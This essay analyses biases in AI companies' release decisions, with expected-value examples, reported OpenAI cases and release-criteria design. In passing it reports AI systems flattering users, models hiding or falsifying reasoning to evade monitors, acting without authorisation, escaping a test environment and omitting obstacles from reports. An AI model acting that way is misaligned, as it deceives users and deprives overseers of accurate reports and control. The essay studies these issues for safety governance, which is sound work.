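Participants who had made the launch decision were more likely to continue, but the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12) once Biyalogorsky and colleagues controlled for what participants now believed about the product. They conclude that managers continued mainly because their early optimism distorted how they read the bad news, which could happen even to people who had not made the original decision. The company's investment was the same in every version of the case, so the study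 cannot show how much the amount spent influenced participants' decisions.

A mild sunk-cost effect and a mild misreading of an alarm can together cause a bad launch when neither would do so alone. An alarm is eight times as likely from a flawed model as from a sound one, so it should multiply the odds of a flaw by eight. A developer that multiplies them by only three puts the chance of a flaw at 25% instead of 47%, but still holds the model because 25% is well above the 14% threshold for holding it. Another developer reads the alarm correctly but feels 20% of the training cost as a loss, which raises its threshold to 26%. It also holds the model, because 47% is above 26%. A developer that makes both mistakes puts the chance of a flaw at 25%, just below its threshold of 26%, and releases the model at the same true expected loss of 23.

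Past failures affect these decisions too. In *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (2026), Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester asked 126 innovation managers to review a new airbag sensor at the last stage before launch. The company had allocated €15.68 million to the project, and launching the sensor would cost another €3 million. The sensor was likely to miss the company's targets for profit, sales and market share. Before deciding, some managers read that they had recently backed a product that failed, and others read that they had advised against a product that then succeeded for a competitor. Managers who read that they had missed an opportunity were more willing to fund the sensor, by about 1.2 points on an 11-point scale.

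The effect was small, and the managers who continued may not have been wrong. The sensor would have missed its targets but still earned about €250,000 a year, enough to recover the remaining €3 million in 12 years. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long the product would sell. A company that has held back a model and watched a competitor succeed with a similar one may likewise be too willing to release its next model, regardless of how much it has spent on that model.

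### Whether release counts as an action

The wording of a decision can also change how many people choose to continue a project. Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, adapted the story of the radar-proof plane in four experiments. The project had spent half of its $10 million when a better competing product appeared. In one version, the project would end unless the manager acted to authorise more money, and in another it would continue unless the manager acted to stop it.

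Participants rated their willingness to proceed from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, the average was 57 when continuing required action and 40 when stopping required action. In the other three, the difference was between 8 and 11 points, and it was not statistically significant in the second experiment. Across all four, the standardised effect was 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.53), which is usually considered small to medium. Feldman and Wong suggest that bad news makes people want to do something, as with the football coach who people thought should change a losing team.

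If the same happens at an AI company, a launch after a failed evaluation could be more likely when an executive has to authorise it than when it goes ahead unless someone objects. But the action in these experiments risked only the company's money, while releasing a model can harm other people. Omission bias may therefore make an executive who has to sign for the release more cautious than the experiments suggest.

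### When people give up too early

Many people abandon projects that they should continue. Cohen and Erev describe an experiment by Zikmund-Fisher (2004) in which participants paid to draw balls from an urn that had an 85% chance of containing winning balls. They should have given up after ten draws without a win, but 75% gave up by the sixth.

Cohen and Erev ran experiments in which participants drew balls from an urn that was equally likely to contain 20 white balls or 15 white and five red. Drawing a red ball earned 30 points and ended the round. Each white ball lost the participant one point on average. In one version every white ball lost a point, while in the other 99% of them earned a point and 1% lost 199. In both versions the best rule was to stop after seven white balls. Some participants decided after each ball whether to continue, and others chose a stopping point before the round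 began.

| Result of drawing a white ball | When participants decided | Rounds stopped too early | Rounds stopped too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always −1 | After each ball | 61% | 33% |
| Always −1 | Before the round | 47% | 47% |
| Usually +1, rarely −199 | After each ball | 26% | 67% |
| Usually +1, rarely −199 | Before the round | 37% | 59% |

Participants deciding ball by ball usually stopped too early when every white ball lost them a point. Their losses were mounting steadily, so this is the reverse of the sunk-cost effect. They stopped too late when drawing usually gained them points. Cohen and Erev suggest that people rely on a few past experiences, which seldom include a rare event.

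AI development may involve both patterns. A long repair that costs money every week and shows no result resembles the urn with steady losses, so a developer may abandon it too soon. A series of launches that mostly go well, with a small chance of serious harm, resembles the urn with the rare loss of 199. A developer could keep launching for too long even if it feels no need to recover its training costs. The comparison is loose, because the participants knew the odds and played 30 rounds.

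### The case that the fallacy is overstated

Gwern argues that the most convincing examples of sunk-cost bias come from large organisations, where the cause may not be psychological. The British government privately regarded Concorde as a commercial disaster, but political and legal obstacles kept both Britain and France from withdrawing. Politicians and officials also had their own reasons to continue, so they may have been making choices that suited them at the public's expense, rather than acting from an irrational attachment to past spending.

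People may also learn more by finishing projects. Someone who always switches to whatever looks best may never complete anything, and so never find out how good their choices were. Switching also has drawbacks, and managers who stop a project may not know why their predecessors started it. Gwern mentions a bank that tried to eliminate sunk-cost bias among its loan officers. The officers found ways around the new system, although the overall results seem to have improved.

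These arguments apply better to decisions about continuing development than to decisions about releasing a finished model. A developer can finish a model, test it thoroughly and learn from the results without releasing it. Gwern's point about organisations does apply to AI companies, where a launch can help an executive's career while harming the company.

Observers reward people who honour sunk costs. In four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, Umphres found that observers rated people who continued after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than people who stopped. When there had been no earlier investment, they preferred those who stopped. In two further experiments with 2,198 participants, observers trusted people who had stuck with a failing course of action 29% more, and those people were in fact 15% more trustworthy.

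Releasing a doubtful model may earn a manager the respect of colleagues who spent years working on it, while cancelling it may seem disloyal. That respect is an incentive rather than a bias. The manager could lose it if the model later harms people, but may benefit from it until then.

### What is sunk when a model is ready

By the time a model is ready for release, the developer cannot recover what it has spent on computing for the training run, salaries for past work and completed tests. Computers that the developer could use for something else are not a sunk cost, because using them to serve the model would mean giving up that other use. Future salaries, the cost of running the model for customers and any penalty for cancelling a contract depend on the decision, so they belong in the calculation. Revenue from a launch belongs there too, but a developer that has already included it in the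 gain of 10 would count it twice by adding it again to "recover" the training cost.

Holding back a model doesn't necessarily waste its training. The developer may be able to train the same model further, reuse the data and software, or apply what it learned from the tests. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, for instance, it kept what it had learned about the trade-off between scope and persistence. But the developer would also keep much of this value if it released the model, and any value that is the same either way is not a reason to hold the model back.

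It could still weaken the feeling of waste. Suppose the developer in the example realises that half of the 40 spent on training will benefit a successor. Only 20 now seems lost, and 60% of that is 12, so the threshold falls from 49% to 31%. After an alarm, the chance of a flaw is 47%, which is now above the threshold, so the developer would hold the model.

This might help a team that sees cancellation as the loss of all its work, but no experiment has tested it on AI developers, and the evidence from the valve case is discouraging. Participants knew exactly how much the company would recover by selling the equipment, and that this was more than the product was likely to earn, but about half of them kept the product anyway. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) reports that senior executives who set their own stopping rules at launch did little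 better.

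## Judging whether a real release decision was biased

A developer can make the best available decision and still release a flawed model. In the release example, a developer that tests its model and gets a clear result should release it, even though there is still a 2.4% chance that the model is flawed. Releasing the same model untested would be a mistake, but nothing would go wrong nine times out of ten. To call a real decision biased, an investigator has to show that it departed from what the decision makers' own evidence and values supported at the time.

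### Why outcomes mislead

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked students to judge a doctor's decision to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and increase his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. Students rated the decision more highly when they read that the man had survived than when they read that he had died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions. Psychologists call this error outcome bias. When asked, students said that outcomes should not affect such ratings.

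Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after an event, that it was more predictable than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) had people read about the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them that one of four possible endings was the true one. Those readers gave that ending a higher probability than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. In the same way, a tester's vague remark can look like a clear warning after a failed launch.

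These findings probably apply to AI better than those of most experiments on how people choose, because the participants judged past events from a written account, as journalists, regulators and the public do after a launch.

An outsider who knows nothing else about a decision can still learn something from its outcome. Suppose half of developers test their models and follow the results, while the other half release them untested. For every 1,000 models each group develops, the careful developers release 20 flawed ones and the careless developers release 100, so a flawed release has an 83% chance of coming from a careless developer. If only one developer in 20 skips the tests, that chance drops to 21%. Once the outsider knows which tests a developer ran and the results, the outcome adds no further evidence about the decision.

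### Reconstructing the decision

An investigator can begin by listing, with dates, only what the developer knew when it decided. Ideally, someone who does not know how the launch turned out should then judge the decision from that list.

The investigator should next look for forecasts of how likely a flaw was and what the tests would find. Forecasts written before the launch are much better evidence than recollections, which hindsight can distort. The investigator should also ask which options the developer considered, since a team that discusses only launching or holding back the model may overlook a limited release or another test. Finally, the investigator should ask who stood to gain from a launch and who would have taken the blame for a failure.

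| Possible cause | Records that would point to it | Another explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of regret | A stricter threshold after a scandal, for a model with the same risks and benefits | The scandal revealed a real danger |
| Overconfidence | A record of forecasts that were too sure; a useful test dismissed as pointless | The team had good evidence that the test would be clear |
| Sunk costs | Past spending given as a reason to launch | The spending will also affect future revenue |
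| Commercial incentive | Launch dates that move with competitors' dates | A competitor's launch changed how much harm the model could add |

Changing the release threshold after seeing the results is an important warning sign of bias, but it doesn't show why the developer made the change. The developer may have loosened the threshold to save an expensive model or tightened it out of fear. It may also have learned from the results that the old threshold was wrong. It helps to ask whether the developer would have made the same change if the results had gone the other way.

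Written probabilities also help to separate bias from values. If a sound release would gain 10, releasing a model with a 47% chance of a flaw makes sense only if a flawed release would lose less than about 11. A company that had earlier put the loss at 60 would need to explain the difference. If it had always put the loss at 11, its decision would be consistent, though outsiders might condemn its lenient view of the harm.

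A lack of written evidence of bias is only weak evidence that a decision was unbiased, because few managers will write that they are launching a model to avoid wasting the training budget. Outsiders judging the three OpenAI decisions below depend heavily on the company's own statements.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI sent this update to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

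Despite the good scores, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold the update based only on these subjective impressions, and that it launched because users in a small trial had responded well. It later said this was the wrong decision.

A missing test could explain the mistake. OpenAI's launch process had no evaluation for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The user trial could not make up for this. It measured approval partly through the same kind of ratings that had helped to train the model, so a sycophantic model would do well in it. If a flawed model passes a test as often as a sound one, passing is no evidence that a model is sound. If this explanation is right, OpenAI was overconfident about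 its tests.

The launch may also have been more reasonable than it now looks. Suppose the chance of a flaw was 10% before the testers spoke, and testers feel uneasy three times as often about flawed models as about sound ones. Their unease would raise the chance to 25%, well above the 14% threshold. But OpenAI could withdraw this update quickly. If the 40% threshold from the earlier example of quick withdrawal applies, launching still has an expected value of 3.75.

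With the same figures, another test like the one in the release example would have been even better, with a net value of 5.0. OpenAI describes its choice as between launching the update and withholding it. If staff saw it that way, they overlooked the option of delaying the launch for a week or two to find out what was bothering the testers.

Commercial pressure may also have influenced the decision. NBC Los Angeles' *AI research takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products*, a CNBC report from May 2025, mentions this launch and quotes industry experts who thought competition was leading AI companies to cut safety testing short. OpenAI certainly wanted users to like its product. But pressure across the industry does not show what decided a particular launch, and a company under no pressure might have trusted the same misleading trial.

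The public record doesn't show how often the testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If testers had doubts about most of these updates and the other updates did little harm, their unease was weak evidence and it was reasonable to overrule them. If they had never objected before, their unease was a strong warning. OpenAI's own verdict on the decision doesn't help much, because OpenAI reached it after seeing the outcome.

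### The delay and release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. OpenAI stopped any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

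On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes great cost and delay to its research, and says monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing as the monitored models use. By 1 September the company had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later, at first restricting the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

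There is a good case that this was sound judgement. The delay lasted less than four weeks and brought information and better safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), when testers tried to trick the models into helping with cyber attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Another test imitated the conditions of the Hugging Face breach with the usual safeguards switched off. Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

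The evidence was weaker than these figures suggest. If Astra's refusals were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting past them within eight tries, though OpenAI's other filters and monitors would have to fail too. The breach test also looked for a failure OpenAI already knew about. On the day of release, OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, because it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information there. A more cautious developer might have delayed again for that reason alone.

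OpenAI also had commercial reasons to launch. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing stock market listings that could break records. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI regarded sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. The company therefore wanted to sell the same ability that made Astra dangerous.

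Fear for its reputation could explain why OpenAI delayed Astra at all. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the Hugging Face breach had started a broader change in thinking at the AI companies. Astra had no part in that breach, but the breach showed that a capable model could escape from a test environment, which was a good reason to take more care with the next one. The delay alone therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI was afraid for its reputation or had learned from the breach.

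An investigator would also check whether OpenAI moved the danger threshold after seeing the results. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, while the Astra decision was still open, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which defines danger levels and the safeguards each one requires. The published evidence suggests that OpenAI did not move the threshold, since it used the same definition of Critical on 7 August and 1 September, and the changes it announced made its requirements stricter.

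Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI had decided beforehand how good the safeguards had to be. On 1 September it declared them sufficient while a new round of attack testing was still under way. If no result from that round could have stopped the launch, the round was useless for deciding whether to release.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI said it would not release the next version, which it had planned to launch in October. Besides the failings in scope and reporting that Saachi Jain described, the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. The article notes that the original report did not name these evaluations.

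The simplest explanation is that the model failed important tests and OpenAI acted on the results. Holding back GPT-6.1 also gave up less than holding back the original Astra would have, because users already had a very similar model. Suppose that a sound GPT-6.1 would have gained only 3 over the existing version, while a flawed one would still have lost 60. The release threshold would fall from 14% to about 5%. A company could apply the same rule to both models, think them equally likely to have a flaw, and still release only the original Astra.

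The timing supports the view that fear of blame influenced the decision. Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. In the previous week, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, and had paused the training of its most advanced models. A harmful launch in October would have brought the company far more blame than usual. However, testers had also found that GPT-6.1 acted without authorisation, so the incidents gave OpenAI better evidence of how much harm that fault could do.

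The decision counts against a simple sunk-cost account, in which a company launches whatever it has paid for, but it doesn't show that the choice was unbiased. In the earlier example, the feeling of waste raised the release threshold from 14% to 49%, so a developer with that bias would still hold back a model it thought 60% likely to be flawed. Fear of blame might also have cancelled out a reluctance to waste the money.

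OpenAI may not have felt that it was wasting much. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. It is also unclear whether OpenAI cancelled the release or delayed it. Engadget called it a cancellation, but Beaumont called it a delay, and Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) describes a document of 18 November in which OpenAI presented it as a delay to allow more time to meet its safety criteria.

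A later launch makes the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 harder to interpret. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and days before Anthropic's stock market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to the new model's safety document, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Poor reporting was one of the reasons for holding back GPT-6.1.

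GPT-6.1 may have been much worse in this respect, or GPT-6.2 may have been useful enough to justify the risk. OpenAI may also have lowered its standard as the commercial cost of waiting grew. To choose between these explanations, an outsider would need both models' scores on the same evaluations and the pass mark OpenAI set before seeing those scores.

### Staff who doubt that some models can ever be released

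*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be made safe enough for the public. Mills cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees who knew the risks feared that executives would put profits first, and several thought executives no longer understood how severe the dangers were.

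The claim that a model can never be released safely makes sense if the tests have stopped working. Mills's sources described models that hide their reasoning, or write a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. If flawed models pass every test as easily as sound ones, a model whose estimated risk starts above the release threshold stays above it until someone invents a better test.

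An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It pointed to a recent delay in pretraining, the first stage of building a model, to give it more time for security. Both companies described their general policies, so it remains unclear whether the staff are right about any particular model.

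Anthropic's point about internal use also affects how outsiders should interpret an unreleased model. In August it disclosed Model 2, a system that its staff were using heavily for coding and generating data but that it had no plans to release. It told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Keeping such a model from the public is therefore not evidence that the developer was cautious or afraid.

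The dispute between staff and executives does not show which side is biased. Staff may dread being responsible for a disaster, and executives may be overconfident about a product they want to sell. At NASA, the engineers' estimates of the shuttle's risk were much more accurate than the managers', but that is only one case. Mills also gives a number of sources rather than a share of the workforce, and the most worried employees have the most reason to talk to a reporter.

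The companies could learn more by asking staff and executives to write down the chance of a flaw and the size of the harm. If both groups put the chance at 20% and still disagree about release, they differ in their values or incentives. If staff say 40% and executives say 2%, either they have seen different evidence or at least one group is misreading it.

### Early release without any bias

Executives who agree with their staff about the risk may still launch early because a competitor might launch first. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that by September of that year, AI executives and researchers increasingly saw themselves in a race they could not safely slow on their own.

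Suppose two developers have similar models, each with a 10% chance of a flaw, and each developer can launch immediately or run the usual test first. If they launch at the same time, each gains 10 from a sound model. If one launches earlier, the leader gains 14 from a sound model and the follower gains 5. A developer with a flawed model loses 60 in every case. The table gives the expected result for one developer, after subtracting the cost of any test.

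| This developer's choice | If the competitor tests first | If the competitor launches at once |
|---|---|---|
| Test first | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| Launch at once | 6.6 | 3.0 |

Launching at once is better for the developer whatever the competitor does. The competitor faces the same figures, so both launch untested and expect 3.0 each, although each could expect 5.9 if both tested. Neither has misjudged the risk or considered sunk costs. A binding agreement to test would help both. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for shared safety standards on similar grounds, so that more cautious developers do not lose out to others.

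The example leaves out much that would favour testing. Real companies compete over many launches, so each can respond when the other holds back, and customers may avoid a company after a bad release. OpenAI's delay of Astra shows that a developer can wait several weeks while racing its competitors. An investigator who suspects that competition caused an early launch could check whether the company changed its testing plans when a competitor announced a date. If the plans stayed the same, that would suggest another cause.

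### Why the most optimistic developer goes first

Having several developers also makes a bad release more likely, even when none of them is trying to win a race. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, and each member judges separately whether the action would do good. The action goes ahead if even one member thinks it would, so the member with the most favourable estimate in effect makes the decision.

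Suppose several developers have equivalent models with a 20% chance of a flaw, above the 14% threshold for release. Their estimates are right on average, but have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of six percentage points. A single developer has a 17% chance of estimating the risk below the threshold and releasing its model. With five developers, the chance that at least one does so is 61%, and with ten it is 85%.

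The effect also works in the public's favour. If the true chance of a flaw were 8%, such a model would be worth releasing, and a single developer would wrongly hold it back about 15% of the time, but the chance that all five would do so is less than one in 10,000. Having many developers therefore protects the public well against needless delay, but not against premature release.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position become less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence before deciding, or ask why others with the same opportunity have held back. AI companies can apply this advice only roughly. A competitor may be holding back for commercial reasons or may not have a comparable model, so its inaction is weak evidence of danger. If all the companies rely on the same evaluations, their errors will be similar, so comparing estimates will reveal less.

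The curse also makes overconfidence harder to detect. Among equally careful developers, the first to launch will usually be one that happened to underestimate the risk, just as the version that scores best in a comparison tends to look better than it is. One overly optimistic estimate from that developer is poor evidence of bias, so an investigator would also need its forecasts for other models, including those it decided not to release.

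## Setting release criteria before the results arrive

Release criteria are written conditions that a model must meet before release, and the developer sets them before it knows the results. They give outsiders something to check, which outsiders lacked for OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2. They may also protect the developer from its own biases, because it writes the criteria before there is a bad result to explain away.

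### Writing the criteria

A developer first names the harms it wants to rule out. For a coding model that works on customers' files without supervision, it might list "deletes files outside its task" rather than "unsafe behaviour", which is too vague to test. This is meant to counter overconfidence, since a team that has to describe how a model might fail may find it harder to assume that it won't fail.

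The developer then sets a limit for each harm. It writes down what it would gain from a sound release and lose from a flawed one, and works out how often the model could fail before the harm outweighed the benefit. For deleted files, the limit might be 1% of tasks. Anyone who wants to move the limit because of a scandal at another company or an expensive training run then has to change the number openly, which makes fear of regret and sunk costs easier to spot. Ideally, developers should set the limits before training, when they haven't yet spent the money they won't want to waste.

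The developer next chooses the tests and their sample sizes. For a 1% limit, it could require the 300 clean trials described earlier, but it would then have about a 26% chance of holding back a good model that fails once in 1,000 tasks. Allowing at most one failure in 475 tasks gives the same protection against a bad model and cuts the chance of holding back the good one to 8%. Fixing the number of tasks also keeps testers from stopping early because the results look good, since a model that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through its first 100 tasks without a failure. Making the test compulsory helps protect against an overconfident manager who would have skipped it.

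The criteria must also cover what happens if the model fails. The developer might hold it back, repair it and test it again on new tasks, because a model retrained on the tasks it failed may learn only those tasks. If the developer has not settled this beforehand, people will argue about it after a failure, when everyone is thinking about the launch date and the cost of training.

Criteria can be wrong, so someone needs the power to override them. Before the launch, that person should write down the reason for the override and name the evidence that the developer lacked when it set the criterion. This rule mainly counters sunk-cost reasoning, since "we have spent too much to stop" is not new evidence about the model. It also counters fear of blame, because an executive who wants to hold back a model that has passed must give a reason too.

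### Retesting until a pass

The criteria should also limit retesting. The test in the release example misses 20% of flaws. If the developer reruns it after every alarm, a flawed model's chance of passing at least once in three tries is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The table compares four rules for 1,000 models, of which 100 are flawed, and assumes that repeated tests are independent.

| Rule for release | Flawed models released | Sound models held back | Average value after test costs |
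|---|---|---|---|
| The first test is clear | 20 | 90 | 5.9 |
| Any one of up to three tests is clear | 49 | 1 | 4.8 |
| The first test is clear, or the next two both are | 23 | 17 | 6.2 |
| Two out of three tests are clear | 10 | 25 | 5.9 |

A developer that retests each model until it passes will release more than twice as many flawed models. If it records only the pass, it will also underestimate the risk, putting the chance of a flaw at 2.4% when the chance for models released under this rule is 5.1%.

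Repeated tests are useful when every result counts. Asking for two clear results after an alarm allows the release of most of the sound models that a false alarm would have held back. Requiring two clear results out of three takes more testing but halves the number of flawed releases. If a flawed release would lose 120 instead of 60, this two-out-of-three rule would be the best of the four.

### Stopping boundaries in clinical trials

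Medical researchers face a similar problem when they check a trial's results before it ends. They usually accept that a drug works if the p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least as large if the drug does nothing, is below 0.05. A researcher who applies that standard at five evenly spaced points in the trial, and stops at the first success, has about a 14% chance of accepting a useless drug.

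When a trial's results are checked several times, statisticians keep the chance of a wrong approval over the whole trial at 5% by setting a stricter standard than usual at each check. Stuart Pocock proposed in 1977 using the same standard every time. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979 a standard that is extremely strict early on and close to the usual one at the end.

| Share of the data collected | p-value needed to stop (Pocock) | p-value needed to stop (O'Brien and Fleming) |
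|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 40% | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 60% | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 80% | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 100% | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Under O'Brien and Fleming's rule, a trial can stop early only if the result is overwhelming, and the early checks make the final test barely stricter. Trial planners often require less evidence to stop a trial when a drug seems harmful than when it seems to work.

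An AI developer could use the same boundaries to compare how often a new model and its predecessor act without permission, checking after each fifth of the planned tasks. It would release the new model early only on overwhelming evidence that it was safer, but could stop the test early on a modest sign that it was worse. The method assumes that the drug stays the same throughout the trial, whereas developers often change a model between tests. After a change, they would need to restart the count on new tasks. Stopping boundaries also protect only against being misled by chance, so they can't correct a trial that measures the wrong thing.

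### Whether managers keep to their own rules

Criteria help only if people follow them. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin ran controlled experiments in which senior executives decided whether to keep a failing new product. According to Biyalogorsky and colleagues, who later used a similar case, between 45% and 100% of the executives kept it, depending on the condition. All 20 academic experts who saw the same financial information chose to drop it. Even in the control condition, 14 of 41 executives (34%) kept the product.

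Boulding, Morgan and Staelin then tested five ways of helping executives to stop. Giving them better information made little difference, and nor did asking them to set their own stopping rule at launch, which some of them ignored. Bringing in a new person to make the second decision worked best, followed closely by committing the executives at launch to a rule fixed for them in advance. Neither brought commitment down to the level of the control condition.

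The students in Munich who set a price limit in advance benefited more from their rule than the executives did from theirs, perhaps because a computer enforced the students' limit, while the executives could change their minds. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation. If it is right, a developer gains little by writing release criteria that its executives can set aside on launch day.

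A stopping rule can even make people more likely to continue. *The goal is attainable* (Liang, 2021) reports an experiment in which 128 business students worked through a version of the same case. Some read that the product needed a market share of at least 25%, and the others were given no minimum. All of them then learned that its share had slipped to 23.75%. Of the students given the minimum, 72.6% kept the product, compared with 50.8% of the others. The difference came mostly from students who had not launched the product themselves, of whom 68.8% kept it with the minimum and 35.5% without. Students given the minimum saw the results as less bad and the goal as easier to reach, so they seem to have treated the minimum as a target they had almost hit.

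Liang ran a second study with 129 students, in which the minimum was 10% and the actual share was 9.5%. This time the instructions said that the company should end the project if the share fell short, but 60% of students with the rule still chose to continue, compared with 43% of those without it. The difference was marginally significant.

A team whose model scores 94% when the criterion is 95% may react in the same way. The developer can decide beforehand whether a narrow miss counts as a failure or leads to a larger sample of a fixed size. These studies concern money and market share, and people might be stricter when a release could harm users. Few companies seem to have tried such rules. Liang cites Sarangee and colleagues (2014), who found no product teams that reported using stopping rules to limit escalation.

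### The criteria at three companies

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers four kinds of severe risk: cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. OpenAI counts harm as severe if, for example, a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. For every category except manipulation, it describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous ability. Before release, it runs evaluations and checks the results against scores, set in advance, that indicate a model may have reached the next tier. If OpenAI considers the risk remaining after safeguards unacceptable, it does not deploy the model until it has added more protection. If it deploys the model, it records why the risk is acceptable and what could invalidate that reasoning.

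These rules include most of the steps above, and they lean towards caution where the evidence is unclear. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, as it later did with Astra. But the framework doesn't give the scores that count as a warning, and the final finding on whether a model has crossed a threshold is a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. OpenAI has good reason to weigh all the evidence, since a badly designed test shouldn't settle the decision, but this freedom would also let a team that wants to launch find fault with whichever test the model failed.

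The company has changed its criteria before. Until April 2025, it said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. It then said it would consider releasing "high-risk" models after taking steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical-risk" model if a competitor had already released something similar (Fortune, 2025). The exception is not necessarily a mistake, because a new release can add less harm when a similar model is already available, but it lets the least careful company loosen everyone else's criteria. The May 2026 document contains no such exception, but OpenAI (2026) calls the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

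Neither framework is designed to catch a model that flatters its users. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised in May 2025 to treat deception, unreliability, invented facts and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. Until then it had used its tests for deception and invented facts mostly to track progress. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 over its scope and reporting suggests that it now holds back models for their behaviour, although in that case it also had poor test scores as evidence.

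The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines levels of dangerous ability, called Critical Capability Levels. Early-warning tests show when a model may be approaching one. Once a model reaches a level, staff must write a safety case, which is an argument that the safeguards are adequate. The company makes the model generally available only after an internal body has approved the safety case. Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind defines the dangerous abilities in advance but decides after testing whether the safeguards are good enough.

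Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now relies less on fixed triggers. Since February 2026, the company has published a roadmap of safety goals as well as regular risk reports, some of which outside reviewers examine. Anthropic (2026) says the reports quantify the risk from all its deployed models. This could in principle come closer to the expected value calculation than a pass mark does, because a quantified risk can be weighed against the benefits. But a developer can judge any number acceptable if nobody has set a limit beforehand.

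### Whether a company can bind itself

Anthropic's earlier policy contained the best-known promise of this kind. The first version, in 2023, sorted models into levels of danger and listed the safeguards each level required. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

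The company's reasons were mainly about competitors. An executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead," and a board member contrasted the new, flexible approach with tying oneself to the mast, Semafor reported. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation. In the earlier example of two competing developers, a developer that keeps testing while its competitor launches at once does worse than one that launches too, which partly supports the company's argument about competitors.

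Measurement was also a problem. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic had said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. A fixed trigger works badly when nobody can tell whether a model has reached it. An investigator would still note that the company gave up the rule just as it was about to matter.

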